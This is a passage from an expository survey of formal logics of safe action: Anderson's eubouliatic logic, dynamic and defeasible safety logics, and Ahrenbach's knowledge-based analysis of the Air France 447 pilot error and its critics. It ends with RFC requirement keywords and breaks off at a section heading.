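By 1996 the group was using its safety knowledge to generate clauses semi-automatically when designing trials, the application it had proposed for rule P. A later European project aimed to combine the domino model and the "safety axioms" of 1994 with an established method for building knowledge-based systems, and apply the result to cancer protocols. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists these objectives but no results. The coordinator's London postcode is that of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, so the project is not evidence that people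 outside the institute took up the rules.

Fox and Das brought the research together in their 2000 book, *Safe and Sound*. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) explained that they turned to logic programming because their software would affect the care of real patients, and they wanted design tools whose formal foundation could give some guarantee of quality. The book's practical result was PROforma, a language for specifying agents that make decisions and carry out plans. Fox and other developers later used it to build LISA, a web-based system for a trial in which doctors adjusted drug doses every week for two to three years. The dosing rules were complex, and errors in ordinary practice were frequent enough to put patients at risk. LISA brought formal dosing rules into the clinic, but its developers wrote them as transitions between states in PROforma, so it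 did not test the modal operators.

All five added operators give yes-or-no results, but the danger from a low white-cell count rises gradually as the count falls. A designer who uses them must pick a threshold, and patients just above and just below it get opposite results though their risks are almost the same. Das (2008), in *Foundations Of Decision-making Agents*, combined logical, probabilistic and modal reasoning in a single approach. Probabilities let a designer state how likely an infection is and decide separately what risk is acceptable.

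## What "safe" means: Anderson's logic of prudence and the safety logics of Bell and Huang

The cancer logic has an operator for safe actions but no truth condition for it. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson had proposed such a condition in 1968, for propositions rather than actions. He named the subject "eubouliatic" logic, after the Greek word for "prudent", and defined "it is without risk that A" as "A implies the good thing". The good thing is a constant, G, which on a hospital ward could mean that the patient survives the night.

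Anderson's definition of obligation, from a year earlier, has the same form, with the constant V for "the violation" or "the bad thing". The two definitions are:

- O A = ¬A → V: A is obligatory if its absence implies the violation.
- Rw A = A → G: A is without risk if it implies the good thing.

### Why the implication has to be relevant

In ordinary propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. If safety and obligation were defined with this conditional, everything that fails to happen would be safe and everything that happens would be obligatory. If nobody sets off a bomb, "somebody sets off a bomb" is false, so it implies the good thing, and setting off a bomb would count as safe. If John drinks a glass of water, "John does not drink the water" is false, so it implies the violation, and drinking the water would count as obligatory.

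Putting a box in front of the conditional, as in □(A → G), removes both results, because the conditional must then hold in every open world. But tautologies such as "it is raining or it is not" are still obligatory, because they are true in every world.

Anderson therefore used relevant implication, under which A implies B only if A has some bearing on B. In the relevant system R, as Lokhorst explained in *The Fuzzy Logic of Prudence and Caution* (2015), A → B can be a theorem only if A and B share a basic proposition or a constant. The denial of "it is raining or it is not" shares neither with V, so logic alone no longer makes the tautology obligatory, whereas standard deontic logic makes every tautology obligatory.

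### What follows from the definitions

Implication in R is transitive. If A implies B and B implies G, then A implies G, which gives a first law of safety:

(A → B) → (Rw B → Rw A)

Anything that guarantees a safe thing is itself safe. For obligation the direction reverses. If A implies B, then ¬B implies ¬A, so if ¬A implies the violation, ¬B does too:

(A → B) → (O A → O B)

If something is obligatory, whatever it implies is also obligatory. Since A implies "A or B", a nurse who ought to give a drug also ought to give it or throw it away. This is Ross's paradox, which also arises in standard deontic logic.

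Another consequence takes two steps. With X for either constant, (A → X) → (A → X) is trivially true. R allows one to swap the order of the conditions, which gives:

A → ((A → X) → X)

If X is the good thing, this means that whatever is the case, it is safe for it to be safe, which is odd but harmless. If X is the violation, A → V means that A is forbidden, and the formula becomes "if A is the case, it is forbidden to forbid A". Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gave the example that if there is slavery, it is forbidden to forbid it. Lokhorst blamed the law (A → B) → (O A → O B) and proposed a weaker rule, which lets one infer O A → O B only when A → B is a theorem. This change is hard for Anderson to accept, because the stronger law follows from the definition of O and the transitivity of implication, so giving up the law means giving up the definition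 as well.

Anderson also assumed that the good thing does not follow from its own absence, ¬(¬G → G). Suppose that A and ¬A were both safe. Then A would imply G, so ¬G would imply ¬A. Since ¬A would also imply G, ¬G would imply G. The assumption excludes this, so A and ¬A are never both safe. If it is safe that John gets up, it is not safe that he doesn't. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the negation of a proposition covers every alternative rather than a particular one, and "John does not get up" covers everything John might do in bed, including setting fire to it.

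### Lokhorst's results

The constants G and V could introduce unnoticed assumptions. One way to check is to look for axioms that generate exactly the theorems that use only O, or only Rw. Lou Goble did this for obligation in 2001, with a long proof based on a semantics for R. Lokhorst found a short proof for obligation and solved the problem for safety, which as far as he knew nobody had addressed.

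The answer for obligation is R plus two axioms:

- (A → B) → (O A → O B)
- O(O A → A): it ought to be that whatever is obligatory is the case.

For safety it is also R plus two axioms:

- (A → B) → (Rw B → Rw A)
- A → Rw Rw A

The proofs replace G with Rw t throughout any derivation that ends in a formula without G, where t is the conjunction of p → p for every basic proposition p in the derivation. Lokhorst showed that every step remains derivable from the two axioms, so the constant G is dispensable. For obligation, O¬t replaces V.

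The safety system is the deontic system with different letters. Each row of this table gives one form and its reading under each constant. Anderson was unhappy with some of the names in the last column.

| Form | With V for X | With G for X |
|---|---|---|
| A → X | A is forbidden | A is without risk |
| ¬A → X | A is obligatory | A is heedless |
| ¬(A → X) | A is permitted | A is risky |
| ¬(¬A → X) | A is optional | A is cautious |

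So every theorem about what is forbidden is also a theorem about what is without risk. The axioms don't make G good or V bad, so someone else must tell a program that reasons with them which outcomes are good and which are bad.

### A glass of water and a bomb

"John drinks a glass of water and detonates a bomb" implies "John drinks a glass of water". So by the first law of safety, if drinking the water is safe, then drinking it and detonating a bomb is also safe. Lokhorst concluded that Anderson's notion of safety is not the everyday one.

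Anderson's own example was chess. White has twenty legal opening moves, and Anderson held that the position after any of them, such as moving a knight to the edge of the board, guarantees that nobody has broken the rules. Lokhorst replied that the description of the position doesn't rule out someone adding a couple of spare kings, which would break the rules. One could defend Anderson by completing the description to say that the knight is there, the other pieces are in place and nothing else is on the board. This works for chess, but outside a game nobody can list everything that John must refrain from doing while he drinks.

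Lokhorst proposed a weaker definition, S A = ¬(A → V), under which A is safe if it does not guarantee the bad thing. The glass of water counts as safe and the glass with the bomb does not. This is the table's formula for "permitted", with V now standing for disaster instead of a breach of rules. The definition is very lenient. Firing a revolver at one's head with one chamber loaded would be safe, because it does not guarantee death. Lokhorst did not present the definition as adequate in general, noting that the *Oxford English Dictionary* distinguishes eleven senses of "safe" and that causes, knowledge, probability and time all seem to matter.

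The 2015 slides identify safety with caution, the last row of the table, and cite the 2008 paper for the idea, but their formula is different and handles the bomb example less well. In the slides, "it is cautious that A" means that the *absence* of A does not guarantee the good thing. If not drinking fails to guarantee the good thing, then "not both drinking and detonating" also fails to guarantee it, since not drinking is one way to avoid doing both. So if the drink is cautious, the drink with the bomb is cautious too.

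### Permitted if it can go well, safe if it must

Dynamic logic avoids the open-ended description by naming the action and listing where it can end. As before, [a]φ means that φ is true in every outcome of a, and ⟨a⟩φ that φ is true in at least one. In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer carried Anderson's reduction over to this setting:

- a is forbidden if [a]V: every way of doing it ends in a violation.
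- a is permitted if ⟨a⟩¬V: some way of doing it ends without one.
- a is obligatory if every way of refraining from it ends in a violation.

A natural definition of safety in the same language is [a]¬h, where h means that harm has occurred. This requires every possible outcome of a to be free of harm, whereas Meyer's permission requires only one acceptable outcome.

Suppose a mountain guide has to get a group past a snow slope above a road. The park forbids setting off avalanches. Crossing the slope has two possible outcomes.

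| Outcome of crossing | V (rule broken) | h (harm) |
|---|---|---|
| o1: the snow holds | false | false |
| o2: the snow slides and buries a climber | true | true |

The formula ⟨cross⟩¬V is true because of o1, so crossing is permitted. But [cross]¬h is false because of o2, so crossing is not safe. It isn't safe with respect to the rule either, since [cross]¬V is also false. A guide who takes "permitted" as reassurance mistakes a claim about some outcome for a claim about every outcome.

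The difference matters more when an instruction leaves a choice. Suppose the guide can also take a detour, which always goes well, or use explosives, which always bring the slope down. We write the choice between them as "detour + blast". In Meyer's logic this choice is permitted because one of its outcomes involves no violation, even though blasting is forbidden. A choice is safe only if both options are safe, since [a + b]¬h is true only if both [a]¬h and [b]¬h are. An instruction that is safe in this sense can therefore leave the choice to whoever carries it out.

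Drinking and then detonating is a different action from drinking, so [drink]¬h does not imply [drink; detonate]¬h, and the bomb example is not a problem. But for a sequence a; b, the formula [a; b]¬h only excludes harm in the state after b. If the climber is buried while crossing and then dug out unhurt, the sequence "cross; dig" ends with nobody buried, yet few people would call it safe. Excluding harm along the way requires [a](¬h ∧ [b]¬h).

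Meyer's permission has the same weakness, and it is harder to repair. If V is true only just after a violation, then "blast; walk home" is permitted, because no new violation occurs on the walk. If V instead stays true forever after a violation, every later action leads to a state where V is true, so everything is forbidden, including calling for help. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, studied what an agent ought to do when somebody has already violated a norm or when the norms require incompatible actions, and proposed a dynamic deontic logic with a notion of optimality as well as one of ideality.

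An action that nobody can perform, such as "fly across", has no outcomes, so "every outcome is harmless" is vacuously true of it. A designer who does not want impossible plans at the top of a list of safe ones can add the condition ⟨a⟩⊤, which means that a has at least one outcome.

### Absolute and normal safety

John Bell and Zhisheng Huang (1998) set out in *Safety Logics* to formalise common-sense reasoning about safety. They began by extending dynamic logic to cover absolute safety, whose core requirement is that an action lead to no harm at all, as in [a]¬h. They then turned to normal safety, which ignores abnormal outcomes, and introduced a Defeasible Dynamic Logic for it, in which further information can overturn a conclusion.

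Bell and Huang also defined a preferential entailment relation for reasoning about actions that end normally. Under this relation, a conclusion has to be true only in the preferred models of the premises, where actions end as they normally do, rather than in every model, as ordinary logic requires. For example, "the guide crossed the slope" can support the conclusion "nobody was hurt", but adding the premise "rescuers were called" can remove that support.

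*Defeasible Modalities* (Britz and Varzinczak, 2013) presents a later, separate system with a detailed account of an operator for normal outcomes. It adds to a Kripke model an ordering of worlds from more to less normal. The operator's formula, written here as [normally a]φ, is true at a world if φ is true in the most normal outcomes of a from that world, those for which no other outcome of a is more normal. If o1 is more normal than o2, only o1 counts, so [normally cross]¬h is true while [cross]¬h is false.

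The comparison covers only outcomes the action can lead to from the present world. Suppose the snow is certain to slide after a warm night, and a small slide, which buries one climber, is more normal than a large one. The small slide is now the most normal outcome of crossing, so crossing is no longer normally safe. A guide cannot judge it normally safe by assuming that the snow will hold, because the snow holds in none of the possible outcomes.

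Britz and Varzinczak distinguished abnormal situations from abnormal performances of an action. If someone toggles a switch in a dark room and the light stays off, the bulb may have already blown, in which case the situation was abnormal before the action. Alternatively, a surge during the switching may have caused the failure, in which case the action itself went abnormally. Their operator covers the second case. The distinction also applies to safety, because an inspection beforehand can find the blown bulb but not the surge.

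Several laws hold for the operator:

- [a]φ → [normally a]φ, so whatever is absolutely safe is normally safe.
- [normally a](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([normally a]φ ∧ [normally a]ψ), so separate guarantees add up to a joint one.
- [normally a]⊥ ↔ [a]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. If an action has any outcomes, some of them are most normal, so normal safety is vacuous only when absolute safety is.

### Normative safety

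The 1998 chapter followed two papers from 1996. *Zhisheng Huang's Selected Publications and Reports* lists the first as *Safety Logic I: Absolute Safety*. The second was Bell and Huang's *Safety Logics II: Normative Safety*. The chapter uses "normal" where the earlier papers use "normative", so the two words may mean much the same thing.

Taken literally, normative safety is safety from breaking norms, and it should have its own formula, [a]¬V. This is close to what Anderson had in mind. He warned that the only risk in his chess example was breaking the rules, and that a poor move is as free of risk as a good one. A player can therefore lose every game while making only moves that are safe in this sense.

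Safety from violation and safety from harm are independent. If the park had no rule about avalanches, crossing would satisfy [cross]¬V but could still bury someone. If the park closed the detour to protect nesting birds, taking it would violate a rule but hurt nobody in the group. The norm-based notion depends entirely on how good the norms are. Its advantage is that the rules of a game or a park are written down, so an inspector can check an action against them without predicting everything it might cause.

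### Almost nothing is absolutely safe

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that every system carries some risk, and calls the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe a common misconception. If the model of the slope included every physical possibility, the detour would not be absolutely safe either, because a climber can slip on any path. No action would then be absolutely safe, so absolute safety could not help anyone choose.

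The best reply is that absolute safety is relative to a model. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post, makes this argument about physical systems. No one will formally verify that Newtonian physics is correct, but one can verify that *if* it is correct, the car will not crash in a given situation. The claim then has the form M → [a]¬h, where M states the assumptions. Doubts about safety become doubts about M, which engineers can test, although M may omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

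Absolute safety can also be achieved for narrow harms. A syringe that holds a single dose cannot deliver ten at once, whatever the nurse or the software does. When an action fails the test, the outcome that makes it fail shows the designer a hazard to remove, which may be more useful than knowing only that the action is unsafe.

### Who decides what is normal

Normal safety is easier to attain, but it depends largely on how outcomes are ordered by normality. A drug company might rank an allergic reaction as abnormal because it is rare. An allergy clinic, where many patients have had one before, would not. The two can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same drug while using the same logic and the same list of outcomes.

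One reply is to use a separate ordering for each action and setting. *Preferential Action Semantics* (1999) argues that preferred outcomes depend on the action and its environment, and so belong in the semantics of each action rather than in a single ordering for the whole theory. A modeller could then rank the drug's outcomes separately for the general ward and the clinic. This does not settle who has the authority to rank them, but it limits each dispute to one action in one setting.

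The definition in Britz and Varzinczak is also helpful because its ordering is partial, so it can leave two outcomes unranked. A harmful outcome is ignored only if the ordering ranks some other outcome of the action as more normal. If nobody has compared the reaction with any other outcome, it counts, and the drug is not normally safe. Anyone who wants to ignore a harm therefore has to justify it, and an auditor can ask for the reason.

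### How likely and how bad

Suppose one patient in a thousand reacts badly to a drug, and a health service gives it to ten thousand people. A reaction seems abnormal for any one patient. If the service treats the whole programme as one action and accepts "normally, this patient is unharmed" for every patient, it must also accept "normally, no patient is harmed" by the law for conjunctions. But if the reactions are independent, the chance that no patient is harmed is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000.

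The service could instead rank the outcomes with around ten reactions as the most normal. Any patient might be among the ten, so the programme would not be normally safe for anyone. Neither ordering shows that each patient runs a small risk while the group is almost certain to suffer a loss. An ordering can rank relief above a reaction, but it cannot show how much better relief is.

Severity disappears in the same way when h covers everything from a rash to a death. Here the logic has a remedy, which is to use a proposition for each harm and hold them to different standards:

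[a]¬death ∧ [normally a]¬rash

This requires that the action never cause a death and normally not cause a rash. The designer still has to decide which harms the strict operator should cover.

To express how likely harm is, one has to add something to the logic. *Fuzzy Eubouliatic Logic* (Lokhorst 2017) makes prudence a matter of degree, because people call actions "very" or "somewhat" prudent. Its degrees of truth lie between 0 and 1, and any two can be compared, but the logic does not supply the degrees, and a degree of prudence is not a probability. A more direct method is to attach probabilities to the outcomes and require that the probability of harm following action *a* be below some limit. This still ignores what the agent knows. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach 2018) extends a logic of knowledge to cover belief and safe action,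 and applies it to an air crash.

The other definitions would still be useful alongside a number. Widen and a co-author at Carnegie Mellon University argued that automated vehicles are not "safe enough" just because they are safer than human drivers overall. Total risk can fall while some of it shifts to other people, or while the computer drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person. For example, the average may improve if fewer passengers die but more pedestrians do. A separate condition for pedestrians, or a rule that the car must stop for them, would still reveal this change.

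## Air France 447: inferring what a pilot did not know from an unsafe action

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. The pilot had pulled the nose up hard just after the aircraft lost some of its automatic protection against stalling. The dynamic-logic definitions of safe action depend on an action's outcomes but not on what the agent knows, so they can classify the pull as unsafe but cannot help explain it. Ahrenbach's Dynamic Agent Safety Logic adds knowledge and belief, so one can infer from the unsafe action what information the pilot was missing.

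### The cockpit at two hours ten minutes

Ahrenbach took the facts from the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator. Two hours and ten minutes into the flight, ice probably blocked a pitot probe, a tube that measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The airspeed indicators disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The controls switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, a mode with fewer protections against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift. The pilot then pulled the nose up aggressively.

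The left-hand and backup indicators falsely showed a very low airspeed. The right-hand indicator's readings were not recorded, and Ahrenbach assumed that it correctly showed cruising speed. *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a research project's summary, describes the temporary failure of the speed sensors as the only mechanical problem. The investigators criticised the cockpit for not displaying safety-critical information clearly. According to Ahrenbach, the only explanation for the pilot pulling back on the stick is that he believed Normal Law was still preventing a stall.

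### Knowledge, belief and safe action

The logic has four operators. Ahrenbach attaches each to a named agent so that one model can cover a pilot, a co-pilot and an autopilot. This example needs only one pilot.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kφ | The pilot knows that φ |
| Bφ | The pilot believes that φ |
| [a]φ | φ is true after the pilot does a |
| [a, safe]φ | φ is true after the pilot does a safely |

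K and B are box operators, each with its own accessibility relation. Kφ is true if φ is true in every world that fits what the pilot knows, and Bφ is true if φ is true in every world that fits what the pilot believes. The actual world always fits what the pilot knows, so whatever the pilot knows is true. The actual world may not fit what the pilot believes, so the pilot's beliefs can be false.

Every action has a precondition for the pilot to be able to do it and a stricter condition for it to be safe. The formula [a]φ is true if, provided that the precondition of a is met, φ is true in the resulting state. The formula [a, safe]φ replaces the precondition with the safety condition. Safety here depends on the state in which the action starts, rather than on its outcomes as with [a]¬h, so pulling the nose up hard in Alternate Law is unsafe even if the aircraft survives.

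An action can change both the facts and what people know. If one person reads the name of an award winner from a card while another watches, only the reader learns who won. To handle this, the semantics replaces the whole model, including both accessibility relations, after each action.

These are the main axioms:

- Kφ → φ: whatever the pilot knows is true.
- Bφ → ¬B¬φ: the pilot does not believe both φ and its negation.
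- Kφ → Bφ: the pilot believes whatever he knows.
- Bφ → BKφ: if the pilot believes something, he believes that he knows it.
- Bφ → KBφ: if the pilot believes something, he knows that he believes it.
- [a]φ → [a, safe]φ: whatever is bound to follow from doing a also follows from doing it safely.
- ⟨a⟩φ → B⟨a, safe⟩φ: the rationality axiom, which Ahrenbach explains as meaning that a pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe.

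Many logics of knowledge also include negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, under which people always know what they do not know. Ahrenbach left it out because he wanted weaker assumptions that real people could meet.

### From the pull to the missing information

Let s be the safety condition for the hard pull. In Ahrenbach's model, s means that the aircraft is in Normal Law and all three airspeed indicators show cruising speed.

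| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨pull⟩⊤ | The pilot pulled |
| 2 | ¬s | The mode was Alternate Law 2 and two indicators showed a very low speed |
| 3 | B⟨pull, safe⟩⊤ | Step 1 and the rationality axiom |
| 4 | Bs | Step 3, since a safe pull requires s |
| 5 | ¬Ks | Step 2, since only truths can be known |
| 6 | BKs | Step 4 and Bφ → BKφ |
| 7 | ¬K¬Ks | Step 6 (explained below) |

Step 7 follows because knowledge implies belief and beliefs are consistent. If the pilot knew that he did not know s, he would believe that he did not know it. But by step 6 he believes that he does know it, and he cannot believe both.

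Steps 5 and 7 together show that negative introspection failed. The pilot did not know that the pull was safe, and did not know that he lacked this knowledge. It also follows that he did not know the pull was unsafe (¬K¬s). Ahrenbach calls this conclusion stronger, but it is weaker than step 7, because anyone who knows that s is false also knows that they do not know s.

Ahrenbach applied the same steps to Copa flight 201, which crashed in the Panamanian jungle in 1992. Faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a bank to the left, so he rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right and it went into a steep dive. A backup indicator was working correctly. The derivation is unchanged if s means that the backup also shows a left bank.

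### The rationality axiom

Step 3 is the most important because it applies the rationality axiom, the only premise that lets us infer what was in the pilot's mind from what he did. The first two steps describe the flight, and the last three rest on general principles about knowledge and belief.

The written axiom does not quite match its explanation in English. By the truth conditions, ⟨pull⟩⊤ is true whenever the precondition is met, so it means that the pilot *can* pull, but Ahrenbach reads it as meaning that he does. Taken literally, the axiom implies that pilots believe every action open to them is safe, so no pilot could know that a possible action was dangerous. Because of its φ, the axiom also implies that if the pull ends in a stall, the pilot believed a safe pull could end in a stall.

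Both problems disappear if we add an action proposition, "the pilot pulls", and replace the axiom with "if the pilot pulls, the pilot believes that s". Step 4 then follows directly, and the remaining steps still hold.

The soundness proof also has a gap at this axiom. Ahrenbach's condition on models is that any result of a safe action in a world that fits the pilot's beliefs must also be a result of that action in the actual world. The axiom requires something closer to the converse, that if the pilot can act in the actual world, he can act safely in every world that fits his beliefs. Suppose he can pull but believes that no pull would be safe. Ahrenbach's condition is met, since there are no safe pulls for it to apply to, but the axiom is false. The gap does not affect the derivation above, which takes the axiom as a premise.

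The inference in step 4 from "the pilot believes the pull is safe" to "the pilot believes that s" depends on a less obvious assumption, that the pilot knows a safe pull requires s. The logic guarantees this because its agents believe everything that is true by definition in the model. It therefore cannot represent a pilot who knows that the aircraft is in Alternate Law but has forgotten that this mode lacks stall protection.

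### What the Coq proofs establish

Ahrenbach did the analysis in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The code defines three agents, twelve control inputs, three control modes and a list of instrument readings. Each reading covers a range of values, such as a nose-up angle of up to ten degrees. An action is a record that includes the agent, the input, the instrument configuration in which the action is possible and the one in which it is safe.

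Ahrenbach proved in this setting that, given the instrument readings of Air France 447 and the hard pull, negative introspection failed for the pull's safety condition. This means the pilot did not know that the condition held, and did not know that he lacked this knowledge. A second theorem generalises the result to any agent who performs an action while that action's safety condition is false.

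The proofs show that these conclusions follow from the axioms, but they are no evidence that pilots satisfy the axioms or that Ahrenbach chose the right safety condition for a hard pull. Ahrenbach also entered some ordinary laws of logic as axioms instead of deriving them. This is harmless if the laws are correct, but Coq does not check whether a set of axioms is consistent.

The theorems are also less specific than the explanation they are meant to support. In the code, the whole safe configuration is one proposition, so the first theorem does not show which part the pilot was wrong about. If one splits the proposition into its parts, step 4 implies he believed all of them, including that the left-hand indicator showed cruising speed. The model does not fit a pilot who saw the low reading and pulled up anyway, trusting the stall protection, though he would be making the mistake Ahrenbach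 describes.

*Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) adds belief, and an operator for changes of belief, to an existing logic of physical motion. In its models of continuously moving machines, a controller makes decisions based on what it has observed and inferred, which may be wrong.

### A monitor for the cockpit

Ahrenbach drew two design goals from the analysis:

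- **Unsafety delivery**, ¬s → K¬s: if an action's safety condition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.
- **Safety negative introspection**, ¬s → K¬Ks: if the condition is false, the pilot knows that he does not know it to be true.

A cockpit that achieves the first also achieves the second, but not the other way round. A pilot who sees two conflicting airspeeds may realise that he does not know his speed, even if he cannot tell which reading is wrong. By the axioms, this is enough to prevent the unsafe action, because a pilot who knows that he does not know s cannot believe s, and so does not pull.

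Ahrenbach was building a prototype monitor to apply this in flight. It would compare the pilot's inputs with the aircraft's state and, after an unsafe input, infer which readings the pilot had missed. It would then dim or remove less important information until the pilot corrected the input. This design avoids adding another alarm for a pilot who already has too much to read. The monitor can detect an unsafe input from the list of safety conditions alone, so it needs the logic of knowledge only to choose what to leave on the display. *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, a University of Missouri master's thesis on an earlier version of the logic, describes its proposed remedy as "not fully explored".

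### Missing knowledge or false belief?

The most detailed criticism comes from *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by researchers at Honeywell and SRI International. They used another proof system, PVS, to reproduce the earlier version, which Ahrenbach had developed with Alwyn Goodloe. They confirmed that the conclusion followed but found the argument "rather unconvincing".

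Their first complaint was that nothing in the axioms connected an action with the condition for doing it safely. One could replace the condition with "today is Christmas Day" and, on any other date, prove that the crash resulted from a failure of negative introspection about the date. If the condition can be any proposition, it can also be a contradiction, and the pilot then believes a contradiction, which the axioms for belief exclude. The axioms as reproduced in PVS are therefore inconsistent, and anything follows from them. The later logic avoids this by giving each action its own safety condition, although an analyst can still enter an irrelevant one.

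Alves and colleagues also argued that false belief explains the accidents better. Steps 2 and 4 already show that the pilot believed s and that s was false. This explanation is simpler and does not need the disputed principle that people believe they know whatever they believe. It also suggests a more direct remedy, which is to correct the belief or challenge the action. They thought software could compare an aircraft's many sensors and find the faulty one better than a pilot could.

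They found it contrived to omit negative introspection from the axioms and then attribute crashes to its absence. Their own calculations partly justify Ahrenbach's omission. With negative introspection added, Bs still leads to ¬K¬Ks, which would now imply Ks. Every belief would then be knowledge, so nobody could hold a false belief. A logic of pilot error that keeps Bφ → BKφ therefore has to drop negative introspection. Alves and colleagues mentioned a compromise that requires negative introspection only for true propositions. This would preserve the accident analyses, since s is false in all of them, but it would turn every true belief into knowledge, even a lucky guess.

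The strongest objection is that the diagnosis may not fit the accidents. Ahrenbach and Goodloe had given the same diagnosis for Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603, which both took off with blocked air sensors. According to Alves and colleagues, those pilots knew that their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them. For Air France 447, Alves and colleagues thought it unclear whether the pilot missed the change of mode or knew of it but not its effect. In both cases he falsely believed that the stall protection was active, but s refers to the mode, so it fits only the first.

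As an alternative, Alves and colleagues built a small model in which the pilot's beliefs are variables that may be out of date. A program that searches every possible run of the model found a four-step path to a stall: the probes block, the pilot notices the conflicting instruments and the disconnected autopilot, he pulls back while still believing the protection is active, and the aircraft stalls. A rule in the model makes him pull back in those circumstances, so this model also depends on an assumption about how pilots behave. They considered both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject.

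### Burns on expected and actual behaviour

An accident model can also start from what people should have done. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Analysing Accident Reports Using Structured and Formal Methods*, Burns (2000) used a deontic action logic to compare expected and actual behaviour. In the notation used so far, a conflict between the two has the form Oφ ∧ ¬φ. The main case was the official report on the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire. Engineers and legislators rely on such reports, so Burns wanted to find omissions, ambiguities and weak arguments in them.

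Accident reports are long, and formal models of them are hard to build and read, so Burns borrowed a step-by-step method from software engineering. The analyst lists the agents in the whole report, then their actions, the data and the causal links, and only then selects a part to formalise. Burns expected this order to reduce confirmation bias. Burns also models people and machines as parts of one system, so that the analyst does not blame an operator for what may be a design fault.

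Burns used the formal model to derive three theorems about lack of staff training, deficient procedures in designs and inadequate scrutiny of designs. An interpreter written in Prolog could run part of the logic and produce traces of behaviour that people without training in logic could review.

Building and analysing the model revealed several deficiencies in the Channel Tunnel report, and Burns concluded that formal methods can make accident reports more accurate. This is good evidence that the method can find faults in a real report, but weaker evidence that the logic was needed, since listing every agent and action is itself a careful way to read a report. Burns's suggestions for future work include further evaluation of the method, the logic and formal accident analysis in general.

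A model of Air France 447 like Burns's could include the norms that the pilot ought not to pull up hard in Alternate Law and that the cockpit ought to display the mode clearly. The pilot violated the first norm and, if the investigators were right, the cockpit design violated the second. Ahrenbach's logic cannot express either norm because it has no operator for obligation. But a formula such as O¬pull ∧ pull does not indicate why the pilot pulled up.

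In *Analysing Operator Error*, Burns's supervisor Chris Johnson used a logic of knowledge to explain an omission described in the official report on the near loss of a Boeing 737 in 1995. A maintenance controller had not consulted the task cards for an inspection, possibly because he expected to find them with the other paperwork in a remote hangar. Johnson's formula derives the omission from the controller's "knowledge" that the cards were there. Ahrenbach reasons in the opposite direction, from the action to what the pilot did not know. Johnson's approach requires the investigator to have independent evidence of what the person thought.

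### Hindsight and stress

Ahrenbach chose the safety condition for the hard pull knowing how the flight had ended. Since the pilot's supposed belief is just a copy of that condition, an analyst can reach almost any diagnosis by choosing a suitable condition. Ahrenbach's treatment of Asiana flight 214, which hit an embankment short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, shows how little the proof constrains this choice. Ahrenbach identifies the unsafe input as pitching the nose down in the text but as a hard reduction in thrust in the formal derivation, and the conclusion is the same with either.

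Ahrenbach answers that the conditions should come from a flight safety manual, covering every action and every possible reading, and that the published example was kept simple for lack of space. This would deal with hindsight, because the conditions would be fixed before the flight, but it would be a large task. In the code, each action record has only one safe configuration, so a pull at a slightly higher speed would also count as unsafe unless someone wrote another record for it.

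The rationality axiom attributes to anyone who acts a belief that the action is safe, which is hardest to defend in an emergency. Ahrenbach notes that pilots in such accidents are often overwhelmed by data, and a startled pilot may pull on the controls by reflex, without any belief about safety. He replies that the axiom is weaker than the assumptions of game theory, because it requires only a "minimally rational" pilot, who does not do what he knows to be unsafe, rather than one who always finds the best action. But a pilot can meet that standard without believing that his action is safe, so the axiom requires more than Ahrenbach's reply suggests.

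Even a calm and rational pilot can break the axiom when every option is dangerous, as on the two flights with blocked sensors. A pilot who knows that every option is dangerous still has to act, and will choose the least dangerous one without believing it safe. One could redefine "safe" as "no more dangerous than any alternative", but the manual would then have to rank actions instead of listing conditions for each.

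A designer can build the axiom into a software agent and check that the agent never chooses an action it believes is unsafe. For human pilots, it is more realistic to assume only that they *normally* believe their actions are safe. Step 4 then becomes a presumption that other evidence can overturn, such as a pilot saying aloud that the speed readings are wrong. A monitor could still use the presumption to decide which instrument to highlight first, but an investigator would need further evidence before stating what the pilot believed.

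## Recommended moves in games: recommendation, permission and obligation

The cancer logic can mark a treatment as recommended, but it has no truth condition that separates a recommendation from an obligation. Writers of internet standards need this distinction constantly, and they have an agreed vocabulary for it. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined the terms for the documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standards:

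- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but that the implementer must first understand and weigh the full implications.
- MAY means that an item is truly optional.

A program that lacks a MUST feature violates the standard, whatever its author's reasons. A program that lacks a SHOULD feature can still comply, provided that its author weighed the consequences. A SHOULD therefore contains a small obligation. Let φ mean that the program has the recommended feature, w that the author weighed the consequences of leaving it out, and N, as before, that all norms are satisfied. The obligation is then:

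□(N → (φ ∨ w))

MUST φ is the stronger formula □(N → φ). An inspector who watches network traffic can often see whether φ is true but not whether w is true, so the traffic can reveal a breach of a MUST but not of a SHOULD.

The formula for SHOULD also treats having the feature and omitting it after weighing the consequences as equally good, whereas under the standard, having the feature is preferable. Formalising a recommendation therefore requires a ranking of the options as well as a norm.

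Bradner asked authors to use MUST only where programs need it to work together or where it limits harm, and never to impose one method when others would do. On this view, an obligation should be as general as its purpose allows. Logicians who study games have arrived at a similar idea.

### What a game recommends

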